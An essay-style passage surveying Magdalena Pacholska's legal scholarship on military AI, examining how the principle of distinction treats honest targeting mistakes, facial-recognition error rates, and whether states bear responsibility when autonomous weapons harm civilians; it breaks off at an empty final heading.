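# Magdalena Pacholska on military AI, the principle of distinction and state responsibility

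## Pacholska's career and the law she works with

Magdalena (Magda) Pacholska is an international lawyer who studies how international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies to military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Her central claim is that existing law can already hold a state responsible when it unlawfully harms civilians with an AI-enabled weapon, because the law places the decision to attack with human commanders, and commanders act for the state. She argues that the real uncertainty is how IHL treats mistakes, a problem older than AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022), published in the Israel Law Review, makes the case at length. The final report on her research project, *Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice*, is on CORDIS, the European Commission's database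 of the research it funds. It states more bluntly that there is no "accountability gap" once an unintended harm counts as a violation of IHL.

### From peacekeepers to military AI

Pacholska studied national security and law in Warsaw, then took a master's degree in international criminal law at the University of Amsterdam in 2014. None of her early publications concern machines. In 2015 the Journal of International Criminal Justice published her article "(Il)legality of Killing Peacekeepers", which won the journal's prize for that year, according to the Asser Institute's profile *Dr Magda Pacholska LL.M*, which lists all her publications. Peacekeepers wear uniforms and carry weapons, but IHL protects them as it protects civilians for as long as they stay out of the fighting. Whether killing one is a crime therefore depends on that person's status at the moment of the attack. The status of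 the person attacked also matters when a targeting system picks out the wrong people.

Pacholska completed a doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2019. Her 2020 book, *Complicity and the Law of International Organizations*, deals with responsibility for violations of human rights and humanitarian law in United Nations peace operations. In these operations, soldiers from several states serve under a UN mandate, often beside local forces, so lawyers have to determine who is legally responsible for a given abuse.

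Before turning to AI, Pacholska advised the Polish military's General Command on legal matters for two years. Her work there dealt with the law of interoperability, which covers the legal side of different forces operating together. The CORDIS grant record for her AI project lists her "hands-on experience as a military legal adviser" among the things the project would draw on, and in her writing on weapons she often corrects other lawyers on how armed forces use a term or make a decision.

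On 1 September 2021 she joined the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for individual researchers. The institute's *Dr Magdalena Pacholska joins the DILEMA Team as Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellow* (2021) announced the appointment. DILEMA stands for Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence. The project had begun a year earlier with money from the Dutch Research Council to study how AI can weaken human agency by wearing away a soldier's own judgement, sometimes subtly, and how to prevent that. According to the institute's *About the Project*, researchers would first ask why humans must keep control over military technology. They would then map which military functions need human control, at which stages and to what degree, and finally look for technical ways to build the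 legal and ethical limits into the systems.

The programme also draws on fields outside law. The institute's *Project Team* page lists Berenice Boutin, an international lawyer, as leader, with Tom van Engers (legal knowledge management), Marten Zwanenburg (military law), Sadjad Soltanzadeh (ethics and philosophy of technology) and Tomasz Żurek (computer science). Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock were writing doctorates in international law, and Marta Bo and Jonathan Kwik were associate researchers. Bo and Boutin worked on questions close to Pacholska's. Bo had written on whether the war crime of attacking civilians can apply when an autonomous weapon carried out the attack. Boutin wrote a paper on state responsibility for military AI, which Pacholska cites as a rare exception to the neglect of the subject.

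Pacholska's part had separate funding of about €263,000 and its own name, *Implementing International Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence in Military Practice (I2 RAMP)*. It ran until 31 August 2024 and had three research questions: whether the challenges of military AI are unusual enough to justify treating it differently from other advanced weapons; whether individuals, states or both can bear international responsibility for wrongs done with it; and how to put that responsibility into effect. The plan for the third question included practical guidelines for states and commanders, but the publications in the final report on CORDIS are all book chapters and journal articles. The report's answer to the third question is that the crucial problem "stems from an unresolved legal classification of targeting mistakes", which largely concerns the content of IHL rather than how to implement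 responsibility.

Pacholska is now at the Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions, part of the University of Haifa. *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025) lists her as a researcher there, and the centre's own biography, *Dr. Magdalena (Magda) Pacholska* (2024), calls her a post-doctoral fellow and puts her Asser fellowship in the past tense. Several web pages are out of date and still place her at Asser, including the profile *Magdalena Pacholska* at American University Washington College of Law, where she has also held a research fellowship. She had earlier presented a first version of the 2022 article at a workshop the Minerva Center organised. She is also managing editor of The Military Law and the Law of War Review.

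### The rules on attacks

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the hostilities. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions in international armed conflicts, provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". If a force bombs an arms depot and kills people living next door, the depot was the object of the attack, and a different rule, proportionality, governs whether the expected harm to the neighbours was excessive. In Pacholska's cases, the civilians themselves were the target, because a person or a system mistook them for fighters.

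In addition to distinction, the law requires attackers to take precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must take feasible steps to spare civilians. How much is feasible depends on the situation. A planning staff with a week to study a building can do far more than a ship's crew with seconds before a missile arrives. Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe verification as an obligation of means and not of result, so a commander who did everything feasible has complied with it even if the target later turns out to have been a group of farmers.

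Pacholska points out that when civilians have been the object of an attack, lawyers in practice concentrate on whether the attacker took all feasible precautions. If the attacker failed to verify the target, they usually find a breach of distinction as well. As a result, they have oddly neglected the case of a commander who checked properly and still attacked civilians. She thinks such an honest and reasonable mistake arguably does not breach distinction.

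### A state's breach and a person's crime

One attack can raise two separate legal questions, whether a state broke its obligations and whether a person committed a crime. Suppose an artillery officer shells a village without checking available drone footage that shows only families there. The state has failed in its duty to take precautions, and the officer's state of mind hardly matters to that conclusion. But to convict the officer of the war crime of intentionally directing an attack against civilians, a prosecutor must prove the officer's state of mind, and carelessness may not be enough. A convicted person goes to prison, while a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation.

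Pacholska treats the two regimes as complementary, without ranking them. Her 2022 article is about what she calls, in a borrowed phrase, a "plain, 'vanilla' violation of IHL", meaning a state's breach of the principle of distinction where no war crime is alleged. Much of the other writing on AI weapons is about whom to prosecute.

The Articles on State Responsibility set out when a state is responsible for a breach of international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed them in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law, which binds states without their signature. They contain almost nothing about how to fight a war. Lawyers call rules on what states must or must not do, such as distinction, "primary" rules. The Articles contain "secondary" rules, which determine when a state has committed a wrong and what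 the legal consequences are.

Under the Articles an internationally wrongful act has two elements:

- **Attribution.** The conduct must count in law as the conduct of the state. A state acts only through people, and the Articles specify which people. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so what a soldier does on duty is the state's own act, even when the soldier exceeds orders.
- **Breach.** That conduct must conflict with an international obligation of the state, such as the duty to verify targets.

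Neither element requires intent to harm. Pacholska calls the regime objective because the mental state of the people involved is in principle irrelevant. However, a primary rule can still require intention. If "directing" an attack at civilians means knowingly aiming at them, then a sincere mistake is not a breach, and the question of attribution never arises. Much of her argument depends on how "directing" is interpreted.

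### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article on machines that learn. People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control it. Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways neither could have foreseen. He concluded that it would then be unfair to blame either of them, and that there would be nobody else to blame.

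Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the problem to weapons in the 2007 article "Killer Robots". Sparrow argued that responsibility cannot fairly fall on the programmers, who cannot foresee what a truly autonomous weapon will do, or on the officer who sends it into battle, who does not control what it targets, and that punishing the machine makes little sense. Since Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

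Both arguments concern blame, which attaches to particular agents. Legal scholars who took up the idea mostly kept that focus, asking whether a court could convict anyone. Pacholska says state responsibility received "rather cursory treatment". She notes that even Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, whose 2015 report against autonomous weapons was titled *Mind the Gap*, accepted that a state's responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily". A few scholars disagreed, arguing that a state cannot be responsible for a machine that is not under its direct and effective control.

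So Pacholska and Sparrow are partly talking about different things. If she is right, an injured party always has a state to pursue once there is a breach. That will not satisfy someone who thinks a particular person must answer for each wrongful killing. Her position on individuals seems to have hardened. In the 2022 article she grants that some military AI may cause "conceptual hurdles" for individual responsibility, but according to the later project report on CORDIS, individual responsibility for violations rests with the commanders who release the weapons.

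### Autonomous and fully autonomous weapons

The gap looks wider for some machines than for others, and governments have never agreed on which machines they mean. In 2019 the UN group of governmental experts on these weapons produced eleven guiding principles but could not agree on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Pacholska deals with the lack of a definition by dividing the subject in two.

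Pacholska uses "autonomous weapon system" (AWS) to mean a weapon that exists today. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the United States both define such systems as weapons that, once a human has activated them, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Pacholska says lawyers are wrong to read "select", as they often do, to mean that the weapon's choice of targets is unrestricted. Selection means analysing and evaluating possible targets, engagement is the attack itself, and existing weapons select only from categories that humans defined beforehand.

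Her main example is the close-in weapon system, a last line of defence for a ship or base. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx are naval guns of this type, and she puts Israel's Iron Dome in the same family. Such weapons rely on automatic target recognition, a technology that dates from the 1970s:

1. People build a library of patterns that correspond to the intended targets.
2. Sensors pick up an approaching object's heat, sound, radar signature, shape or trajectory.
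3. The software compares those readings with the library.
4. If they match, the system works out the best moment to fire.

Navies buy these guns because the whole sequence can be over before a sailor could have made sense of the radar screen. But the gun does not determine what counts as a threat.

Pacholska reserves the term "fully autonomous weapon system" (FAWS) for a hypothetical lethal machine-learning system that can change its own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework. She adds that humans would be unable to call off its attack. She reports that many military experts regard the idea as fantasy, and she considers it only because the fear of such weapons persists. A FAWS is the only kind of weapon she suggests the law might treat as an agent of the state that fields it.

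The division is useful, but the first category is less uniform than Goalkeeper and Phalanx suggest. A drone's software might learn to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs and then be frozen by its makers before delivery. Because it cannot rewrite its rules in the field, the drone is an ordinary AWS by Pacholska's definition. But engineers chose only the photographs and the label "tank". Training produced the library of patterns, and the crew may have little idea what else the software will identify as a tank. Matthias's worry about prediction therefore applies to the drone to some degree, even though it is nowhere near a FAWS. Much depends on how far a commander must understand and test such a weapon before relying on it, which is a question about precautions.

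## When a mistaken attack on civilians breaks the rule of distinction

Pacholska develops her position through a hypothetical case. State Alpha is fighting an armed group called Beta on foreign soil, and because another state controls Beta, the conflict counts as international. Alpha defends a base near the front line with an automated gun. The gun is a close-in weapon system like the Phalanx, but it can fire on people as well as missiles. Pacholska says real work on such versions is classified. The gun's software treats people as a threat if they carry a weapon, come inside a set perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or keeping off the roads. It excludes anyone in an allied uniform.

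One evening Beta attacks a village a few kilometres away. The villagers flee, many of them with machetes in case Beta's fighters catch up, and approach the base after dark through the fields. The gun's software picks them out as a possible target. Alpha's commander orders lights and audio warnings, and the villagers keep coming. Here she splits the story in two:

- In Variant I, the commander asks human sentries to look. They confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises the gun to fire.
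- In Variant II, the gun is fully autonomous. It needs no confirmation and fires by itself.

The villagers are the object of the attack both times, and none of them is taking part in the fighting. Pacholska finds a breach only in Variant II. In Variant I the commander verified the target as far as the urgency allowed, and she assumes that no other precaution was feasible. Alpha has then broken no rule of IHL and has nothing to answer for. Whether the wrong information came from advanced software or from the sentries' eyes makes no legal difference to her. In Variant II Alpha plainly did not do everything feasible to verify the target, so it breached both precautions and distinction. (Why the gun's fire counts as Alpha's conduct is a question of attribution.)

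Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian. This should help the villagers, but Pacholska argues that in the rules of engagement of states bound by the protocol, an immediate and apparently hostile threat usually displaces the presumption. She cites the United Kingdom's declaration, made when it ratified the protocol in 1998, that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

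The sentries would presumably have given the same wrong answer in Variant II, so asking them would have saved nobody. Alpha is still in breach, because the duty is to make the effort, and a commander has minutes to do so when people are crossing a field on foot.

### Whether the attacker's belief matters

Alpha escapes responsibility in Variant I only if an honest and reasonable mistake takes an attack outside the prohibition. Lawyers disagree about that.

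On the objective reading, whether an attack breaks the rule does not depend on what the attacker believed. The prohibition in Additional Protocol I makes no reference to the attacker's state of mind. The treaty's separate list of grave breaches, which states must prosecute as crimes, includes attacks on civilians only if they are wilful, so the drafters evidently added a mental element where they wanted one. Pacholska credits this argument to the international lawyer Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne. If it is right, Alpha broke the rule in Variant I however careful its commander was.

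Marko Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah argued for the opposite reading in a 2021 brief on the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. They said that "directing" an attack at someone implies some intent, and that an honest and reasonable mistake could negate that intent. Pacholska favors this reading but calls the support for it in case law and state practice "modest". The support may be weaker than that.

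Pacholska's best authority is the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body set up after the two countries' war, because hardly any other body has had a mandate to rule on state responsibility for violations of IHL. In 2005 the commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but saw no evidence that Eritrea intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Pacholska takes this as a clear holding that distinction has a subjective element. But the passage she quotes does not deal with gunners who mistook houses for barracks. The commission may have meant only that shells fired at soldiers also destroy houses. As she notes, it had also limited itself to "serious" violations.

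Her second case is a 2017 High Court ruling in London on arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The court described distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". The Court of Appeal later explained that the dispute was about the meaning of "serious violations". Pacholska concedes that the High Court therefore arguably did not need to settle the meaning of distinction.

Pacholska also cites the official positions of three states. Israel's 2009 report on its operation in Gaza calls a commander's intent critical in reviewing distinction. Under New Zealand's military manual, a decision to attack a place honestly believed to be military does not become unlawful if the place turns out to be civilian. The American manual tells commanders to decide in good faith on the information they have. New Zealand's text supports her argument most directly, while the American one could equally describe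 the duty to verify. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified Additional Protocol I. Pacholska adds that apparently no state has taken the contrary view, but it is hard to infer from their silence that other states agree.

She also appeals to the Rendulic rule and to the maxim that nobody is bound to do the impossible. The Rendulic rule comes from a 1948 criminal judgment in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg judged a German general on the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. She says only that her argument assumes the rule applies to states as well. She is suitably careful in calling her conclusion "defensible".

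States often make *ex gratia* payments to the families of people they have killed by mistake, without admitting any legal duty. Milanovic inferred that states do not regard such mistakes as violations. Pacholska calls this argument "feeble", although it supports her own side, because states also make such payments for obvious violations. The United States did so after its aircraft struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which US forces had mistaken for a government intelligence headquarters under Taliban control.

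The Kunduz case also limits what a mental element could mean. The attackers did not intend to hit a hospital, yet the American military's own investigation found that they had breached the rule of distinction as well as the duty to take precautions, because they had not taken feasible precautions. A careless mistake is therefore a breach of distinction even if nobody meant to harm civilians. The two readings give different results only when attackers did everything they could and were still wrong, and in practice most disputes will be about whether they really did everything they could.

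### Mistake of fact or technical error

Pacholska writes that faulty or incomplete intelligence is the most frequent cause of the outcomes IHL is meant to prevent, and complains that lawyers preoccupied with killer robots pay little attention to AI in intelligence and surveillance. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) still describes the relationship between intelligence and the law as seldom discussed.

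Pacholska leaves open whether it is a mistake of fact or a technical error when a commander acts on wrong intelligence from an AI system. Lawyers do not traditionally treat harm from a technical error as a breach of IHL, and they usually class a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, which excuses the state because the event was beyond its control. A mistake of fact raises the question of what the commander did to verify the target, so a state has a reason to call the error technical.

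If a guided bomb's steering fin jams and the bomb falls on a market nobody aimed at, the weapon has malfunctioned. Suppose instead that image-analysis software labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher, and the commander orders a strike that hits the truck. The weapon worked, but the commander's belief was false. This looks like a mistake of fact, even though the belief came from a machine.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of error in software that proposes targets to a human who decides. The software can malfunction and classify someone as a target who does not show the features it is designed to detect. Or it can work as designed and select a civilian who does show those features. Alpha's gun made the second kind of error. The villagers did carry weapons, ignore the warnings and keep off the roads. It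 would be wrong to call their deaths a technical error, because the gun did not malfunction.

Pacholska cites the war in Yemen as a sign that states already abuse the excuse of error. In 2021, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported that the Saudi-led coalition's own investigators frequently blamed civilian deaths on "technical error", with no apparent change in the coalition's procedures afterwards.

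AI could make such repetition more common. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Taylor Woodcock says that AI reproduces the mistakes of existing targeting practice systematically and in a way that is hard to contest. A human analyst may misread one photograph, but software with the same flaw will misread every similar one until someone corrects it. The repetition ought to count against the state, because a mistake it could have noticed early becomes harder to call reasonable each time it recurs.

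### Facial recognition

Engineers can at least measure how often facial recognition software is wrong. Rosenzweig and Pacholska consider what would follow if armed forces used it to choose whom to attack. The software finds a face in a photograph or video, converts data about the face into a mathematical formula called a faceprint, and compares the faceprint with a database.

Identifying individuals by matching is useful against members of armed groups who live among civilians, if the attacker already knows who the members are. A wrong match there can mean killing a bystander. Matching is of little use in a conventional war between uniformed armies, where soldiers are lawful targets whoever they are. It also doesn't help with a civilian who briefly takes up arms, because the test is the civilian's conduct.

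Rosenzweig and Pacholska report that facial recognition software is over 99% accurate in ideal conditions, with photographs taken for the purpose. With images taken in motion or against a cluttered background, the error rate can reach 20% or more. Users can set a confidence threshold below which the software reports no match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people sought. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition software, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used a threshold of 80%, while it recommended 95% for police work. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information on the thresholds armed forces would use.

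How reliable a match is also depends on the task. Identification means picking a person out from among others, and authentication means confirming that someone is a particular person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone scans a crowd of 10,000 people, ten of whom are on a target list. Its software recognises all ten, but also wrongly matches 1% of everyone else to someone on the list. About 100 of the resulting 110 alerts are false, so an alert has about a 9% chance of being correct. Now suppose a unit has followed person X to a house and is already 90% sure that the figure at the door is X. With the same software and false-match rate, a match raises that to about 99.9%.

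Rosenzweig and Pacholska expect armed forces to use authentication when killing combatants and identification when killing civilians who take part in hostilities. If so, armed forces would be using identification, the less trustworthy kind of match, where bystanders are most exposed. The article quotes another scholar who suggests that scanning crowds against a database could save innocent lives. It might, but only if soldiers treat an alert as a reason to check more carefully.

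The article then compares two operations:

- In scenario A, an elite unit goes after person X. A drone's camera and software authenticate the target, and the unit's commander gives the order to attack.
- In scenario B, an armed drone goes after person Y, whom it is to attack when she is alone in a secluded place. It authenticates her and kills her on the strength of the match.

In both scenarios, they assume that the person is a lawful target, that the need is imminent, that no excessive harm to others is expected and that nothing less than killing would suffice. If the unit in scenario A acts on the match at once, they see no legal difference between the two. A human helps only by checking the match against other information. This refines the 2022 scenario, which readers could easily take to mean that the commander's presence made Variant I lawful.

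They suggest that using an unreliable system could violate a duty of care, a duty to guard others against foreseeable harm. A mistaken attack based on a false match would then be indiscriminate and would also violate the victim's right to life. They say only that this "could be argued", and they do not ask for perfect accuracy. They also do not say how unreliable a system must be before using it is unlawful.

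### The 97.53% figure

Rosenzweig and Pacholska compare the software with people instead of setting a legal minimum. They put human performance at recognising faces at 97.53%. If the images are good and the software's confirmation rate is above that figure, they see no need for a further human check, especially when time is short. They also point out that fear and exhaustion cause soldiers to make more mistakes but do not affect software.

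The figure is too weak to support this argument. Its only source in the article is a 2017 item on a biometrics news site about record results by Ping An Technology, a Chinese company. Nothing in the article connects the figure with soldiers, let alone soldiers watching a drone feed at night, and the remark about exhaustion is a reason to think it would not hold in combat. The figure also combines two errors with very different consequences, killing the wrong person and letting the right one go.

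Even with a better figure, comparing soldiers with software would not measure what a soldier can add to the software, and the decision to keep the soldier depends on that. A second check can be worth having even if it is worse than the first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software wrongly matches one bystander in 100, and that a soldier looking for other signs wrongly accepts one in ten of those bad matches. Together they let through one in 1,000. The gain shrinks if the soldier is looking at the same blurred image, and the soldier will also reject some correct matches.

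Klaudia Klonowska and Woodcock object generally to setting humans against AI. According to the Asser Institute's *[New publication] Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), they argue that it hides how the two interact and change targeting, and that the usual measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations. In Stories of Purpose The Hague's *AI in the battlefield*, they add that this interaction can cause unintended consequences even when a system performs well.

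*The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) defends the comparison between machines and human soldiers, and maintains that combat with machines will eventually be more humane. It is fair to ask critics of a machine how often soldiers make the same mistake. The answer can help in choosing which method to adopt, but it cannot show that a commander verified a particular target. Rosenzweig and Pacholska themselves conclude that, for now, a human in the process is probably the only safeguard against unreliable matches in the field.

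### What it takes to verify a machine's output

Wolf gives the fullest answer to what that human, and everyone before them, should be doing. In an attack that relies on target-proposing software, someone must first decide which class of people the force may lawfully attack, how to sort people into that class, and which features to sort by. People are then sorted, and the force must find the person selected and confirm that it has the right one. A mistake at any step can kill a civilian, so Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies at each one. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building, an error that careful legal analysis of the intended target did not prevent.

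Rosenzweig and Pacholska stipulate that the target is lawful, which assumes a lot when the target is identified by facial recognition. The software may correctly match a face to a name that should never have been on the list, and no confidence threshold would prevent that error.

Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. The first step is therefore to measure how often the system proposes civilians as targets, and how many of those errors the operators catch. A measure that halves the errors justifies considerable delay if two proposals in ten are wrong, but may not if only one in 100 is. Stricter criteria can also cause a force to miss real targets. In one of Wolf's examples, a person who shows every chosen feature is a target with 99% probability, but a force that requires every feature misses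 half of the real targets.

This assumes that the force knows its error rate. Klonowska says in the University of Amsterdam's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026) that engineers constantly update the models and data of military systems, and that updated systems usually cannot be adequately tested. An error rate measured last month may therefore not apply to the software now in use.

Wolf describes two ways an operator can check a proposed target. The first is a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at the proposal and some of the data behind it and judges whether it seems right. Time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, weaken this test. The second is to check some feature the software has not used.

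Alpha's sentries seem to have checked only what the gun had already registered, that an armed group was crossing the fields towards the base in spite of the warnings. They might instead have looked for children, or for signs that the group was running from something. The commander might have asked whether there was fighting nearby, and would have learned that Beta was attacking a village a few kilometres away. Pacholska excludes these checks by assuming that nothing more was feasible. She can assume this in a hypothetical, but a real inquiry would spend most of its time on whether it was true.

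It would also have to examine the earlier choice of features that the gun treats as hostile. In farming country, a blade and a path through the fields are poor signs of an enemy. The treaty places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it is debatable whether that includes people who set up a gun months earlier. If Wolf is right that the duty covers the choice of features, Alpha could be in breach in Variant I even though its commander did nothing wrong that night.

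## How a state becomes responsible for harm done with military AI

In Variant II of Pacholska's hypothetical, Alpha's fully autonomous gun kills the villagers without human approval. She finds that this breaches IHL, but Alpha is responsible only if the breach also counts as its own conduct, and no soldier chose the target. She argues that the relevant conduct is a commander's earlier decision to use the gun.

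### From the commander to the state

Her argument has four steps:

1. IHL places the duties of distinction and precaution on the people who plan or decide on an attack. A weapon cannot take those duties over, however independently it works.
2. A commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets cannot meet those duties while using it. The wrongful conduct in Variant II is therefore the commander's decision to use the gun at all.
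3. The commander belongs to the armed forces. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state.
4. Under Article 7 this remains true if the commander exceeded authority or disobeyed instructions. If Alpha's headquarters had forbidden the autonomous mode near villages and the commander switched it on anyway, Alpha would still be responsible.

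Pacholska writes that attributing an act to a state depends on legal rules, not physical causes. She quotes the Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti, for whom an act belongs to a state "only because a legal provision says so". She adds that attribution does not require proof of guilt or of a causal link between the physical action and the harm.

That is right about attribution, but causation matters again in deciding what Alpha owes. Under Article 31, a responsible state must make reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused. Alpha could concede that it should have asked the sentries in Variant II and still argue that the omission caused no deaths, since they would presumably have given the wrong answer. The outcome would depend largely on whether the wrong was using the gun at all, as Pacholska says, or only failing to check the target it selected.

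In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022), Boutin gives causation a larger role, arguing that a state is responsible only if human conduct caused the breach or contributed to it. An operator who formally supervises a system too fast to follow may contribute nothing to the breach. For example, the operator of an air-defence system in automatic mode may have an abort button but only moments to use it and little idea of what is happening outside. In such cases, Boutin looks to the people who decided to adopt the system, set its limits and switch it on. They are also state organs, so the state is responsible under Article 4. Like Pacholska, Boutin therefore finds no responsibility gap for states.

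On Pacholska's account, though, an investigator would examine the conduct of the commander who authorised the weapon, while on Boutin's the decisive conduct may have occurred years earlier, when a ministry bought a targeting system without testing it.

Boutin also argues that a state can be responsible before it has used a system. States must ensure respect for IHL, and under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I they must review new weapons. Boutin derives "compliance-by-design" from these duties, which requires states to build international obligations into a system from the start. If engineers find that a system cannot comply, the state must stop developing it or give humans a larger part in its operation. A state that buys from a contractor must ask how the product works and test it, and commercial secrecy does not excuse a failure to do so. In her article, Pacholska leaves these earlier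 duties to other writers.

### State responsibility and criminal guilt

A criminal conviction is much harder to obtain this way. Marta Bo's 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap is about the mental element of the war crime of attacking civilians. A commander who fielded a barely tested gun can reply that it was supposed to shoot fighters. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the crime's mental element.

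So there may well be a gap in criminal law, but that would not undermine Pacholska's claims about states. She cites Daniele Amoroso, who favours individual responsibility, and Daniel Hammond, who favours state responsibility, without taking a side, so she is not arguing that states should answer instead of soldiers. The commander could still be tried after Alpha paid reparations, and an acquittal would not clear Alpha.

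### The proposal to treat a weapon as an agent

Pacholska has a reservation about her own route to state responsibility because it always depends on a commander's wrongdoing. She reasons that the commander would then have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges. She imagines a FAWS so complex that its users struggle to understand it. The weapon has passed its Article 36 review, and the commander uses it in conditions like those in its tests, but it malfunctions and attacks civilians. She thinks it seems unfair to put that commander before the military justice system.

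International law has no general rule making states responsible for their objects, including weapons. It has only special regimes, such as the one that makes a state liable for damage done by a space object it launches. Pacholska therefore suggests treating a FAWS as an "agent" of the state that deploys it.

The word "agent" does not appear in the Articles on State Responsibility, but the International Law Commission's commentary on them often uses the phrase "organs or agents" without defining it. Pacholska takes a definition from the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries*. The court defined a UN agent as anyone, paid or unpaid, whom a UN organ had charged with carrying out one of its functions or helping to do so, "in short, any person through whom it acts". Pacholska admits that the court had humans in mind, but she sees nothing in the definition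 that prevents its use for objects. She would read Article 4 as if it covered "organs or agents". The attack would then be directly the state's own act, with no need to find the commander at fault.

She presents this as a proposal for what the law should be, and says nobody has ever used the idea. She also confines it to state responsibility, so the machine would not become a legal person or a moral agent, and nobody could hold it accountable. She says lawyers would still have to establish how rules written for state organs would apply to objects. They might also ask whether a state's responsibility for its objects could be a general principle of law, perhaps modelled on the strict liability for damage by animals that many countries have. She also wants more research on what mistakes of fact mean in IHL.

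### Objections to the proposal

The 1949 opinion is a weak basis for this argument. After its mediator Folke Bernadotte was murdered in Jerusalem, the UN asked whether it could claim compensation for harm done *to* its agents. A broad definition of "agent" protected people who worked for the UN, and the court had no reason to consider harm done by an agent, let alone by a machine.

The commentary on the Articles is a more serious obstacle, because under it an act of the state requires a person or group of people to have acted or failed to act. Pacholska cites this passage and accepts that, on a plain reading, only human conduct counts. That is hard to reconcile with her assurance that the proposal leaves the foundations of the Articles intact. She also expects little controversy among states, since they would be answering only for their own equipment. This seems optimistic, because states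 often avoid admitting liability even for their pilots' mistakes.

Boutin considers a similar idea for future systems that might evolve beyond human control and whose link to any human decision could be too weak. This version relies on Article 8, which covers people who are not state organs but act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Boutin would rather preserve the role of humans, and calls this solution problematic because it would support the view that machines have moral agency or legal personality.

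Article 4 is the better choice if anyone does adopt the proposal. J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel argued in 2016 that a state could not be responsible for a fully autonomous machine without direct and effective control over it. That objection is strong under Article 8, since a FAWS is by definition a weapon that humans cannot call off. Article 4 does not require such control. A soldier on duty who ignores every order is still an organ of the state, and by analogy Article 7 would cover a machine that had rewritten its own rules.

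The Castels' objection hardly affects Pacholska's main argument, which relies on the commander's decision and not on the machine's conduct. Rebecca Crootof's "War Torts", also from 2016, reached the opposite conclusion, and Boutin lists it among works that find attribution straightforward. Boutin also cites it on strict liability, under which a state would be liable for harm even if it had been careful. Strict liability would address cases where the commander is not at fault more directly than the agent proposal does, but Boutin says it would need new rules.

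Neither Pacholska nor Boutin raises what may be the biggest difficulty. Attribution makes an act the state's, but does not make the act a breach. If an honest and reasonable mistake breaks no rule, as Pacholska held in 2022, whose state of mind counts when the attacker is a machine? There are three candidates, and each causes trouble:

- **The commander's.** A commander who relied on a reviewed and tested weapon has made an honest and reasonable mistake. There is no breach, and the state escapes in the very case for which Pacholska designed the proposal.
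- **The machine's.** A tribunal could treat the software's output as a belief that the villagers were hostile. It would then have to decide whether the software had been honest and reasonable, which comes close to the moral agency that Pacholska denies to machines.
- **Nobody's.** The state would be responsible whenever a FAWS attacked civilians. This is clear and good for victims, but it would make the machine's error a breach where a sentry's identical error was not. That would change the rule of distinction itself, which is much more than Pacholska's "minor tweak" to attribution.

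The unfairness that prompted the proposal also looks doubtful. If the commander did everything feasible, then on Pacholska's 2022 reading there was no breach and so nothing to charge the commander with. If the commander did less, charges are not obviously unfair. The state could be in breach while the commander was blameless only on the objective reading of distinction, under which belief is irrelevant. But the state would then already be responsible through Article 4, and nobody would need to accuse the commander. The proposal would be needed only if a weapon were so independent that no human decision was close enough to count as the attack.

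If an AI weapon malfunctions, a state could accept the weapon's conduct as its own and still plead *force majeure*, the usual excuse for a mechanical failure. The plea should probably fail, because a state cannot use this excuse under Article 23 if it assumed the risk, and it looks very much like a state assumes that risk when it fields a weapon that can change its own rules.

### The reasonable commander

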